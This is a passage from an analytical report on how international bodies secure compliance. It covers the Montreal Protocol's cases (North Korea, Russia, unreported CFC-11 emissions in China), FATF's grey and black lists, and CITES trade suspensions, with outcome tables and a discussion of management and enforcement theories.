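North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable" and said its plan had always depended on foreign equipment and technology, which UN sanctions had blocked. The treaty's fund had approved $22.9 million for the country by 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*, but only about $0.7 million more by 2020. The agencies that ran its projects confirm that sanctions ended the work. The sanctions, which the Security Council imposed over nuclear tests, removed the help that the ozone treaty normally relies on. But they don't explain why North Korea stopped answering letters, and it has not asked for the non-financial help it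 could still receive.

In July 2026 the Committee told the secretariat to find a reliable way to communicate with North Korea, through a third country if necessary, and to work out what assistance the sanctions allow. North Korea had not yet reported its 2025 figures.

### Russia and its neighbours, 1995 to 2002

A similar case preceded the suspension of North Korea's trade in the 1990s, although the secretariat does not count it as a suspension of rights. Industrialised countries had to end production and consumption of CFCs by 1 January 1996, with small exemptions. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland told the other parties that they might miss the deadline and asked for more time. The secretariat treated their joint statement as a self-report, and these became the first cases formally submitted under the procedure.

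Poland and Bulgaria had fairly minor problems. Belarus, Ukraine and Russia needed costly projects to replace equipment, and Russia also had to close the factories that supplied much of the region.

The parties met in Vienna that December and refused a general extension. They asked Russia for a detailed plan and allowed it to export CFCs only to other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, which were not to resell them. The parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection. The restriction protected countries that had already paid to switch, because cheap Russian CFCs could have undercut the substitutes. But Russia still exported to countries outside the permitted group in 1996, and smugglers brought newly made CFCs into Western markets labelled as recycled CFCs, which were legal to trade.

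The parties had more influence over the money. Russia was too developed to qualify for the treaty's own fund, so aid came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund for environmental projects. According to Victor, the Facility made its money conditional on the Committee's approval of each country's plan. This gave the Committee, which could only make recommendations, power in practice over millions of dollars.

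Russia kept making CFCs for five years after the deadline. In 1998 the parties accepted yearly targets through 2000, and ten donor governments pledged about $19 million through the World Bank to shut the factories. Seven plants stopped production in December 2000, and the parties recorded Russia's return to compliance in 2002. Belarus and Ukraine followed similar plans with money from the Global Environment Facility. So did several smaller former Soviet states, such as Latvia, Lithuania and Azerbaijan, whose cases reached the parties between 1996 and 1998.

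Aid was probably the main reason Russia closed its CFC plants, since they closed only once donors had agreed to pay for the closures. The export limits helped by shrinking the market for Russian CFCs. The collapse of Soviet industry had also reduced demand at home, which made closure easier than it would have been in 1990. Because the money came with a threat to withhold it, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the aid from the effect of the pressure, and Russia's compliance does not count as compelled.

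### The Multilateral Fund and the ban on trade with non-parties

Two features of the treaty made governments want to join and comply before the Committee had any case against them. The first is the Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals in poorer ones. For example, the Fund can pay for the new machinery a refrigerator factory needs to stop using CFCs, and for training technicians. A committee of fourteen governments, from donor and recipient countries, approves the projects.

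In 2023 donors agreed to provide almost $1 billion, the largest amount so far. Meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties approved $695 million for the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund had by then approved first-stage plans, worth $174.5 million, for cutting HFCs in 91 countries, and that almost all parties had met their initial HFC targets.

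The protocol also bans trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 parties could not import these chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. The ban later covered some products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and some of its export markets. A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

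The Fund and the trade ban both appear to have brought countries into the Protocol. China and India refused to join until the parties agreed to create the Fund, then joined in 1991 and 1992. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so a trade ban alone would have threatened them less. South Korea depended on exports of appliances and cars and joined in 1992 without the same promise of aid, so the ban is the more likely reason it joined.

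After a country has joined, the Fund matters more than the trade ban. Victor concluded that the Fund's money had done more than the Committee's questioning to get developing countries to report data. The ban now affects few countries because every country has joined the original treaty, but it still applies to those that have not ratified later amendments. In 2010 the parties found South Korea in breach for exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a country that had not ratified one of those amendments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16*. South Korea had already taken steps to stop the exports.

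The ban also discourages governments from leaving, because a government that quit the Montreal Protocol would become a non-party, and the remaining parties would have to stop trading these chemicals with it. North Korea, by contrast, could quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty without any automatic penalty.

### CFC-11 and the emissions nobody had reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, apart from small exempted uses, and reported production was close to zero. Old foam still released the gas, but those emissions should have declined slowly. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012.

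The team worked this out from air samples taken at remote stations. CFC-11 lasts about half a century in the atmosphere, so scientists can calculate how fast its concentration should fall without new emissions. The actual decline had slowed by about half. Concentrations in the northern hemisphere had also risen relative to those in the southern, which placed the source in the north, and other pollutants in the Hawaiian samples pointed to East Asia.

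A second study, published in 2019 and led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, narrowed down the location. It combined frequent measurements from Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather models to trace polluted air back to its origin. Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest remains unexplained, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

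In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported a likely cause of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Eighteen Chinese companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China's government accepted that illegal production existed but argued that the amounts it had found were too small to explain the measurements. It inspected foam makers, raided illegal workshops, prosecuted offenders and began to build its own monitoring network. Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average.

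The timing partly supports the view that exposure and Chinese enforcement ended most of the illegal production. Emissions of related chemicals in eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have started before the first study appeared.

The Implementation Committee missed the breach because it relies on what governments report. The illegal producers did not declare their output to the Chinese government, so China's report omitted it. Comparing import and export records would not have revealed it either, because factories in China could make and use the chemical without moving it across a border. Even a precise measurement of emissions does not prove a breach, because the treaty limits production and consumption, and the gas might come from old foam.

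Other governments could still have filed a complaint after the 2019 study was published, but none did, so the treaty's most important detection in decades led to no finding of non-compliance. The parties asked for more research and information without naming China. The only decision on China in the secretariat's list is from 2005 and concerns a different group of CFCs. Governments may have held back because confronting China would have risked its cooperation while it was acting on the problem.

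There is a similar gap for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Measured emissions exceed reported and estimated ones by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. In November 2025 one delegation wanted scientists to examine the discrepancy in eastern China more closely, but the parties removed the reference after a dispute over naming a region, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Multilateral Fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects. More monitoring stations would make future illegal sources easier to locate, but a government would still have to be willing to name them.

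### Whether compliance was simply cheap

Sceptics argue that the treaty worked because industry had substitutes for CFCs, so governments gave up little and any procedure would have looked successful. This is partly true. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, several could profit from selling the replacements, and no army depended on the chemicals as some depend on nuclear weapons.

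In 1987 the main substitutes were not yet in commercial production. Companies invested heavily in them once the treaty had guaranteed that their competitors would face the same limits, and the Fund then lowered the cost for developing countries. Compliance was therefore cheap partly because of the treaty's design. It was not cheap for everyone. Russia needed foreign money to close its plants, and Chinese foam makers broke the law decades later because CFC-11 still saved them money.

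The objection is strongest for deliberate defiance. The parties have rarely faced a government that wanted to keep making a banned chemical and was prepared to bear the consequences. North Korea is the closest example, and the usual mixture of advice, money and deadlines has so far failed there.

### The dispute over the Committee's seats

The procedure depends on a committee whose members governments must choose by agreement. In November 2025 the Eastern European group could not agree on its candidate. Five of the Committee's ten seats stayed empty for the first half of 2026.

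The parties held an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok on 14 July to fill five seats on the Committee. Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy, Armenia announced that their group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties elected all five members by acclamation. The meeting took 50 minutes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). The Committee met four days later, and Azerbaijan's representative had to leave the room while members discussed her country's late HFC figures.

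The delay did little harm because the Committee still held its mid-year meeting. But a longer deadlock would have left nobody to review the plans or recommend what to do about North Korea.

### Outcomes

The secretariat's list gives only titles for most cases, which doesn't show why each government complied, so the table covers eight cases with more detail. It classes Israel and South Korea under the body's own pressure by default because they faced no specific threat and received no aid. The table omits Zambia because its corrected figures showed no breach. It also omits China's CFC-11 production because nobody formally raised it, although it was larger than most of the breaches that were raised.

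| Episode | Response under the Protocol | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania, missing data, raised by 1995 | Threat to cut off funding | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (by 1995) | Yes, by the threatened loss of aid |
| Russia, CFCs, raised 1995 | Export limits, yearly targets, conditional aid | Complied after compliance assistance (2001) | Not counted, aid and pressure combined |
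| South Korea, exports to a non-party, raised 2010 | Finding | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2010) | No |
| Libya, HCFCs, raised 2015 | Plan and assistance | Complied after compliance assistance (2025) | No |
| North Korea, HCFCs, raised 2020 | Plan, cautions, trade suspension | Still open | No |
| Israel, HCFCs, raised 2025 | Plan requested | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2025) | No |
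| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, HFCs, raised 2025 | Finding, revised plan | Still open | No |
| Tajikistan, HFCs, raised 2025 | Finding, plan requested | Still open | No |

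## FATF and CITES: penalties applied through banks and trade

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering, and CITES regulates trade in endangered species. Both penalise countries far more often than the OPCW, the IAEA or the ICAO Council do, and both rely on others to carry out the penalties. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries as risky. CITES asks its members to stop buying a country's wildlife. Governments often pass new laws to escape these penalties but don't always apply those laws.

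### FATF evaluations and lists

The G7 created FATF in 1989 without a treaty. Its forty Recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify customers and how states freeze terrorists' money. Governments have made a political commitment to follow them but are not legally bound to do so, so an "episode" here means a broken commitment, not a breach of law. FATF has about forty members, but regional partner bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories.

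Officials from other governments check compliance through a mutual evaluation. They judge whether a country's laws match the standards and how well the system protects the financial sector in practice (Dutch Ministry of Finance, letter to parliament, 2025). The two grades can differ widely, because a country may have a model law against money laundering but never convict anyone under it.

A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) describes the process for countries that make too little progress. FATF reviewers draft an action plan with the government, which makes a high-level political commitment to complete it on time. The country goes onto the "grey list", and its government reports regularly to the reviewers. When the government has completed the plan, the reviewers visit to check that the reforms will last. FATF's Plenary,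 the meeting of all its members, then decides by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

FATF puts countries with more serious failings on its "black list". It asks all governments to require extra checks on business with these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing accounts that the countries' banks hold abroad.

FATF's black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar in November 2026. Its grey list had 22 names in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported, and added none. That left 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon,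 Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories, publicly listed 112 and removed 85 after reforms, according to FATF's *"Black and grey" lists*. FATF cites this 76% removal rate as proof that listing works. But the rate doesn't show relapses, because FATF stops counting a country as removed once it returns to the list. At least 11 of the 18 countries now on the grey list, including Kenya, Vietnam and Iraq, had been removed from it before. Some may have let their reforms lapse, while others may have kept them but failed a harder test, since FATF began grading results as well as laws in 2013.

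### How a listing becomes a cost

Governments and banks often treat grey-listed countries more strictly than FATF asks. FATF does not call for extra checks on these countries, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers. The US Treasury tells American banks to take FATF's lists into account when they assess risk. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes a separate European list of high-risk countries, which usually follows FATF's.

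Suppose a furniture maker in Nairobi sells chairs to a shop in Chicago. The payment passes through an American bank where the Kenyan bank keeps a dollar account. Once Kenya is on the grey list, the American bank may ask who owns the furniture maker, demand invoices and raise its fees. If the Kenyan bank brings in little business, the American bank may close the account because that is cheaper than doing the checks, and honest customers would lose access to dollars too.

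Since 30 June 2026, British law has automatically required extra checks only on customers from countries on the FATF's black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). It previously required them for the grey list too. British firms must still apply the checks wherever they find a high risk for other reasons. The change should spare grey-listed countries some needless cost, though it gives them slightly less reason to get off the list quickly.

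### Studies of the effect on money and laws

Researchers disagree about how much a listing costs a country. The largest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. The paper covers 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and uses machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. It estimates that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list.

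*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. It found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) covered 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and did not confirm that listing generally reduced capital flows.

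These results are not directly comparable, because the number of payments can fall slightly while their value falls sharply, and the third study included earlier lists. The IMF estimate still looks high for a measure that formally requires nothing of banks. Countries often join the list when they also have wars, debt problems or corruption scandals, and no statistical method can fully separate out the effects of those. The safest reading seems to be that listing has a moderate economic cost that varies a great deal between countries.

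The evidence on laws is more consistent. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime. Listed countries acted sooner, and the effect was stronger in those more closely tied to international banking. Fear of losing money may therefore change a government's behaviour even where the actual loss is small.

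### Pakistan's prosecutions

FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in June 2018, with an action plan that eventually ran to 34 items. Pakistani authorities had long tolerated militant groups that attacked India. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. India and the United States hold the group responsible for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In 2022 another court jailed Sajid Mir, a suspected planner of those attacks whom Pakistani officials had earlier described as dead. FATF removed Pakistan from the list that October.

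Pakistan also passed new laws, but the convictions are better evidence that the pressure worked, because they were politically difficult and Pakistan had resisted similar demands from India and the United States for years. The IMF, which agreed a loan with Pakistan in 2019, pushed it to finish the same plan, but this was more an addition to the pressure from the listing than a separate explanation for the convictions. India maintains that the militant groups still operate, and a handful of convictions can't disprove this.

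Black-listing has achieved much less. Iran ratified two UN conventions, on organised crime and on terrorist financing, but attached reservations that FATF considers too broad. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator Finanssivalvonta, reports that by October Iran had also created a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. Iran had still not completed most of its 2016 action plan. FATF noted that North Korea had increased its connections to the international financial system, which countermeasures are meant to limit. Other sanctions had already shut both countries out of most legal banking, so FATF had little left to threaten them with.

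### More laws than convictions

FATF's own figures show that countries have improved their laws more than their enforcement. In a 2022 review, it calculated that countries' average compliance with its legal standards had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but it gave 97% of evaluated countries low or moderate marks for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. Wahl (2025), in *MONEYVAL*, describes a similar gap among the 33 countries and territories evaluated by FATF's regional partner body for much of Europe. Most brought their laws closer to FATF's standards in 2024, but weaknesses remained in their investigations.

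FATF has tried to close this gap and now asks for results as well as laws in its action plans. Bulgaria had passed reforms after FATF put it on the list in October 2023, but in June 2025 FATF still wanted better investigations and prosecutions and kept the country on the list for another sixteen months. A new round of evaluations, which began in 2025, gives more weight to results. According to FATF (2026), each country now gets a list of the most important improvements to make within three years.

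Prosecutions are a better measure than laws, but a government can also bring them for show, by pursuing easy cases against minor offenders before the reviewers arrive. Because the reviewers visit at the end of the plan, a country has less reason to keep up its efforts once it is off the list.

### Who gets listed

Poor countries have complained for years that the grey list punishes them for lacking money and trained staff. They have a point, because a country without enough prosecutors will fail FATF's assessment however willing its government is. It may then lose some of the investment it needs to pay for more prosecutors.

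In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review (FATF 2024). It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors hold over $10 billion. It will review one of the UN's "least developed countries" only if members agree that the country poses a significant risk, and it can give such a country two years to improve instead of one. FATF expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. The change does not help those already listed, such as South Sudan, Haiti and Yemen.

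In June 2026 FATF revised its standards so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. It has also invited officials from non-member countries, including Jamaica and Nigeria, to take part in its meetings as guests, in response to complaints that a small group judges everyone else.

FATF has more difficulty with powerful countries. It has never grey-listed a G7 country, though it has listed some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. It has also listed some rich places, such as Monaco, which spent more than two years on the list from June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026).

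In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for knowing who really owns its companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. A smaller country that did the same would have good reason to fear being listed by FATF.

FATF's treatment of Russia is more debatable. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stands, but it has not put Russia on either list despite repeated Ukrainian requests. FATF decides by consensus, so any member that trades with Russia can block a listing. Defenders of FATF can argue that the lists are for countries with weak financial controls and that Russia did fairly well in its 2019 evaluation. FATF did list Russia in 2000, and removed it two years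 later after Russia passed a law against money laundering.

### How CITES suspends trade

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, took effect in 1975 and has 185 parties. The Congressional Research Service report *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* describes the treaty's three lists of species. Appendix I covers species that trade could drive to extinction, and the treaty bans nearly all commercial trade in them. Appendix II covers species that may be traded under controls, and Appendix III covers species that one country has asked others to help it protect. Exporters need permits, which customs officers in the importing country check.

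The CITES permit system makes a penalty easy to apply. The Standing Committee, a group of governments chosen mostly by region, can recommend that all members suspend trade with a country, and members' officials then refuse that country's permits. The recommendation isn't binding, but members can lawfully follow it because the treaty lets them set stricter import rules than it requires.

According to CITES, a country first receives technical help, and trade is suspended only if necessary. A suspension can cover one species or every species on the treaty's lists. The usual reasons are a missing wildlife law, missing annual reports, or exports that a country cannot show are sustainable. In March 2015 the CITES committee recommended suspending commercial trade with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Laos and Nigeria because they had not submitted plans to fight ivory smuggling, according to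 Travel Communication's *CITES Recommends Suspension in Trade of Listed Species* (2015). The following January it acted against particular exports, including Congolese grey parrots, Fijian corals, and seahorses from Guinea and Senegal. Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet* adds that another 14 members had sixty days to submit overdue reports or face sanctions.

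According to CITES, 66 suspensions were in force in January 2018 under its procedure for unsustainable exports, each covering one species or group of species from one country. In early 2025 the procedure had 91 open cases, many of which had not led to a suspension. CITES lists the suspensions in force and announces each withdrawal separately, so it provides no success rate to compare with FATF's 76%.

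Many CITES trade suspensions last for years. According to a CITES paper for its Standing Committee, 24 countries had been suspended for more than two years. Only four had adequate wildlife laws, and five had sent no annual reports since 2010. Governments often wanted to resume trade but lacked the money or scientists to show that exports would be safe for the species.

A CITES trade suspension can protect a species even if the country never complies, because it closes the legal market, whereas suspending a country's vote at the OPCW does nothing about its weapons. The trade suspension does not stop smugglers, who operate without permits.

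### Thailand, 1991 to 2016

Thailand joined CITES in 1983 but passed no law to apply it, and dealers used the country to move animals and plants taken illegally elsewhere. In April 1991 the Standing Committee called for a suspension of all trade with Thailand in listed species. Thailand exported orchids and reptile skins, so the penalty hurt legitimate businesses as well as smugglers. Thailand passed a wildlife protection act in February 1992, and the Committee lifted the suspension that April.

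The new law left a large gap because an older Thai statute treated domesticated elephants as working animals, whose owners could legally sell their ivory. Traders passed off smuggled African ivory as Thai, and Bangkok became one of the world's largest ivory markets.

In July 2014 the CITES Standing Committee gave Thailand until March 2015 to control its ivory trade or face another full suspension of trade. Thailand passed an ivory act in January 2015, gave African elephants legal protection, and made owners register their ivory. Owners declared about 220 tonnes. TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, found that the number of ivory items openly on sale in Bangkok fell by 96% between 2014 and 2016, although some sales moved online.

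Thailand's two responses took about the same time, but only the second clearly changed what shops sold. In 1991 the Committee asked for a law, which Thailand passed. Its 2014 request was for control of a particular market, and outsiders could check the result by counting goods on sale in Bangkok. Campaigners had also been pressing the Thai government for years, but the government met a deadline it had good reason to fear missing, so the threat of suspension is the better explanation.

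Mexico responded even faster, though with fewer results. Its fishermen illegally catch totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China, and their nets drown the vaquita, a porpoise with perhaps ten animals left. In March 2023 CITES told members to suspend commercial trade with Mexico in all listed species because its plan to stop the illegal fishing was inadequate. Mexico produced an acceptable plan, and CITES lifted the suspension in under three weeks. In 2022 the Mexican navy had already begun sinking concrete blocks that snag nets, and illegal fishing around them started to fall before the penalty.

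Rich countries do not always escape CITES penalties. In 1992 the Committee recommended suspending trade with Italy, a major producer of reptile leather, and lifted the measure the next year after Italy tightened its law. In 2018 the Committee found that Japan had broken the treaty by landing meat from sei whales caught on the high seas, but gave it time to comply and did not recommend a suspension. Japan stopped those catches, left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and began hunting sei whales in its own waters, where the CITES rule on high-seas catches does not apply.

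CITES's main answer to the complaint about poor countries is a Compliance Assistance Programme, which it set up after its 2019 conference to help governments with long-standing compliance problems. The programme is sensible because penalties can't provide the biologists that some governments lack, but CITES has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund to pay for it.

### Outcomes

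FATF's cases count as outside pressure because banks and other governments decide for themselves how to treat a listed country. CITES's cases count as the body's own penalty or threat because the Standing Committee decides on trade suspensions and members only carry them out. The table covers a few well-documented cases, so it doesn't show how often either body succeeds overall.

Bulgaria does not count as a case of compelled compliance, because it was also cleaning up its financial system to adopt the euro, which it did in January 2026 while still on the FATF grey list.

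| Episode | Formal reform | Changed practice | Outcome | Compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, terrorist financing, listed 2018 | New laws | Convictions of militant leaders | Complied after outside pressure (2022) | Yes, by the grey list |
| Bulgaria, money laundering, listed 2023 | New laws | Enough investigations to satisfy FATF | Complied after outside pressure (2026) | Not counted, euro entry also a motive |
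| Iran, terrorist financing, plan agreed 2016 | Two conventions ratified with reservations | Little | Still open | No |
| Thailand, no wildlife law, raised 1991 | Wildlife act | Partial, ivory market continued | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (1992) | Yes, by lost trade |
| Thailand, ivory market, raised 2014 | Ivory act | Open sales in Bangkok fell by 96% | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2015) | Yes, by threatened loss of trade |
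| Japan, sei whales, raised 2018 | Ended landings from the high seas | Moved the hunt to its own waters | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2019) | Not counted, wider change in whaling policy |
| Mexico, totoaba plan, raised 2023 | Acceptable plan | Some, but it began earlier | Complied after the body's own penalty or threat (2023) | Yes, for the plan only |

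## How often compliance was compelled, and what explains it

The case tables in the previous sections list 45 episodes. In nine of them, the evidence ties a state's return to compliance to a penalty or the threat of one. In four of those nine, all under the Montreal Protocol or CITES, the effective penalty was the body's own, and each time the state stood to lose money or trade. No state in the tables returned to compliance because it had lost a vote.

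### The pooled record

ICAO has two columns because its disputes between states and its safety concerns follow different procedures.

| | OPCW | IAEA | ICAO disputes | ICAO safety | Montreal Protocol | FATF | CITES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Breach found by the body's own checks | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| Access refused | 1 | 4 | – | 0 | – | 0 | – |
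| Penalty imposed under the body's own rules | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Complied after the body's own penalty or threat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Complied after compliance assistance | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Complied after outside pressure | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Complied after a change of government | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not comply | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
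| Still open | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Compelled compliance** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A dash means the category does not apply, either because the case involved no inspectors or because the failing, such as a missing law, was never hidden. FATF's three penalties are listings. All six breaches under the Montreal Protocol were found from figures that governments had supplied themselves or had failed to supply.

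Refusing access has mostly worked for the governments that tried it. Assad kept the OPCW's investigators out until he fell, and allowed the IAEA only some sampling in 2024. North Korea never opened its two waste sites, and Iran's bombed plants are still closed to inspectors. South Korea, the exception, turned inspectors away but then disclosed its experiments in 2004. No penalty secured access for inspectors in any of the five episodes.

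The row for compliance after the body's own penalty or threat is weaker evidence than its ten episodes suggest. Five are there by default, because the state received no aid and faced no specific threat. A sixth, Japan's sei whaling, coincided with a wider change of policy. The remaining four are Mauritania's missing data, Thailand's two wildlife cases and Mexico's fishing plan.

An overall success rate would mean very little, because the IAEA and ICAO dispute columns are close to complete while the Montreal, FATF, CITES and ICAO safety columns are samples of well-documented cases. The FATF column has three episodes, although FATF removed two countries, Algeria and Namibia, from its grey list in June 2026 alone. Adding all of FATF's removals, or the 49 safety concerns that governments have cleared at ICAO, would raise the overall rate without changing the results for the bodies in The Hague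 and Vienna.

The episodes also differ too much in seriousness to average, since Egypt's unreported uranium would count as much as North Korea's bomb. Chayes and Chayes (1993) raise the same problem for treaties in general in *On Compliance*, asking how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The episodes are not independent either, because seven countries account for 24 of the 45. Russia has five, Iran has four, and Libya, Pakistan, Syria, Thailand and the United States have three each.

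### How long penalties take

The delays below run from the breach to the first penalty, except for Iran and Thailand, where they run from exposure because the failings were older. The true delays in those two cases were therefore longer.

| Case | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, airline certification | ICAO audit, January 2015 | First refusals of new routes, March 2015 | 2 |
| North Korea, plutonium | False declaration, May 1992 | IAEA aid cut, June 1994 | 25 |
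| Syria, sarin at Latamenah | Attacks, March 2017 | Suspension of rights, April 2021 | 49 |
| Iran, secret enrichment | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 52 |
| North Korea, HCFCs | End of 2019 | Trade suspension, November 2025 | 70 |
| Russia, Flight MH17 | Missile strike, July 2014 | ICAO ruling, May 2025 (no penalty yet) | 130 |
| China, CFC-11 | Rise in emissions, from about 2013 | Exposure, May 2018 (no penalty) | 64 to exposure |

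Most of the delay came at a different stage in each case. Investigators took 37 months to attribute the Latamenah attacks, and the OPCW's members then took a year to punish Syria. With MH17, Australia and the Netherlands filed their complaint after 92 months, and the ICAO Council took another 38 to rule on it. Better forensic work would have shortened the delay over Latamenah but would have done little to speed up the MH17 case.

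Iran's case moved quickly at first. Findlay dates the Director General's first report to September 2002, a month after Natanz was exposed. The Board then took three years to find Iran in non-compliance, and sanctions followed fifteen months later. In the CFC-11 case, nobody noticed the rise in emissions for about five years. Once scientists had published it, governments spent much of their July 2018 meeting on how to respond, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2018), but they never made a finding. North Korea's HCFC case was slow because the parties were patient. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the suspension cites three earlier decisions, from 2020, 2023 and 2024, in which the parties cautioned the country.

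Snapback shows how little a fast procedure can save. Its 30-day clock started only about six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits.

Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's former Director-General, argues in his foreword to Trapp and Tang that people who might use chemical weapons would hold back if they were certain of being identified and punished. A penalty that comes after four years, when the attacks have stopped, can do little to create that certainty. But a quick penalty doesn't guarantee compliance either. Thailand faced the quickest penalty in the table and complied, while North Korea faced the second quickest and left the IAEA three days later.

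### Management or enforcement

Two schools of thought explain records like this one differently. The American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes assume that governments tend to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but defend it as the more useful starting point. They give three reasons. Reassessing whether each obligation is still worthwhile would take officials' time, so ministries follow the rule unless something has changed. Governments help write the treaties they sign, so the terms at least partly reflect their interests. And officials generally feel bound by law, which is why they negotiate the wording so carefully.

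If that is right, most breaches need an explanation other than defiance. Chayes and Chayes offer ambiguous wording, a government's lack of capacity, and the time that large social or economic changes take. They treat these as defences in the legal sense, which can excuse conduct that looks like a breach. They think deliberate violation is rare, and cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become seriously inconvenient. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and prefer to clarify the rule, help the government and keep talking.

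In their reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is usually high and penalties are rare, but think this is more because the treaties require little than because of the governments themselves. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and still makes few mistakes. A school board member might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra has switched to easier music.

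A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. A model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff illustrates why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Both countries gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general rule is that the violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gains by cheating, whether or not that matches the harm to others.

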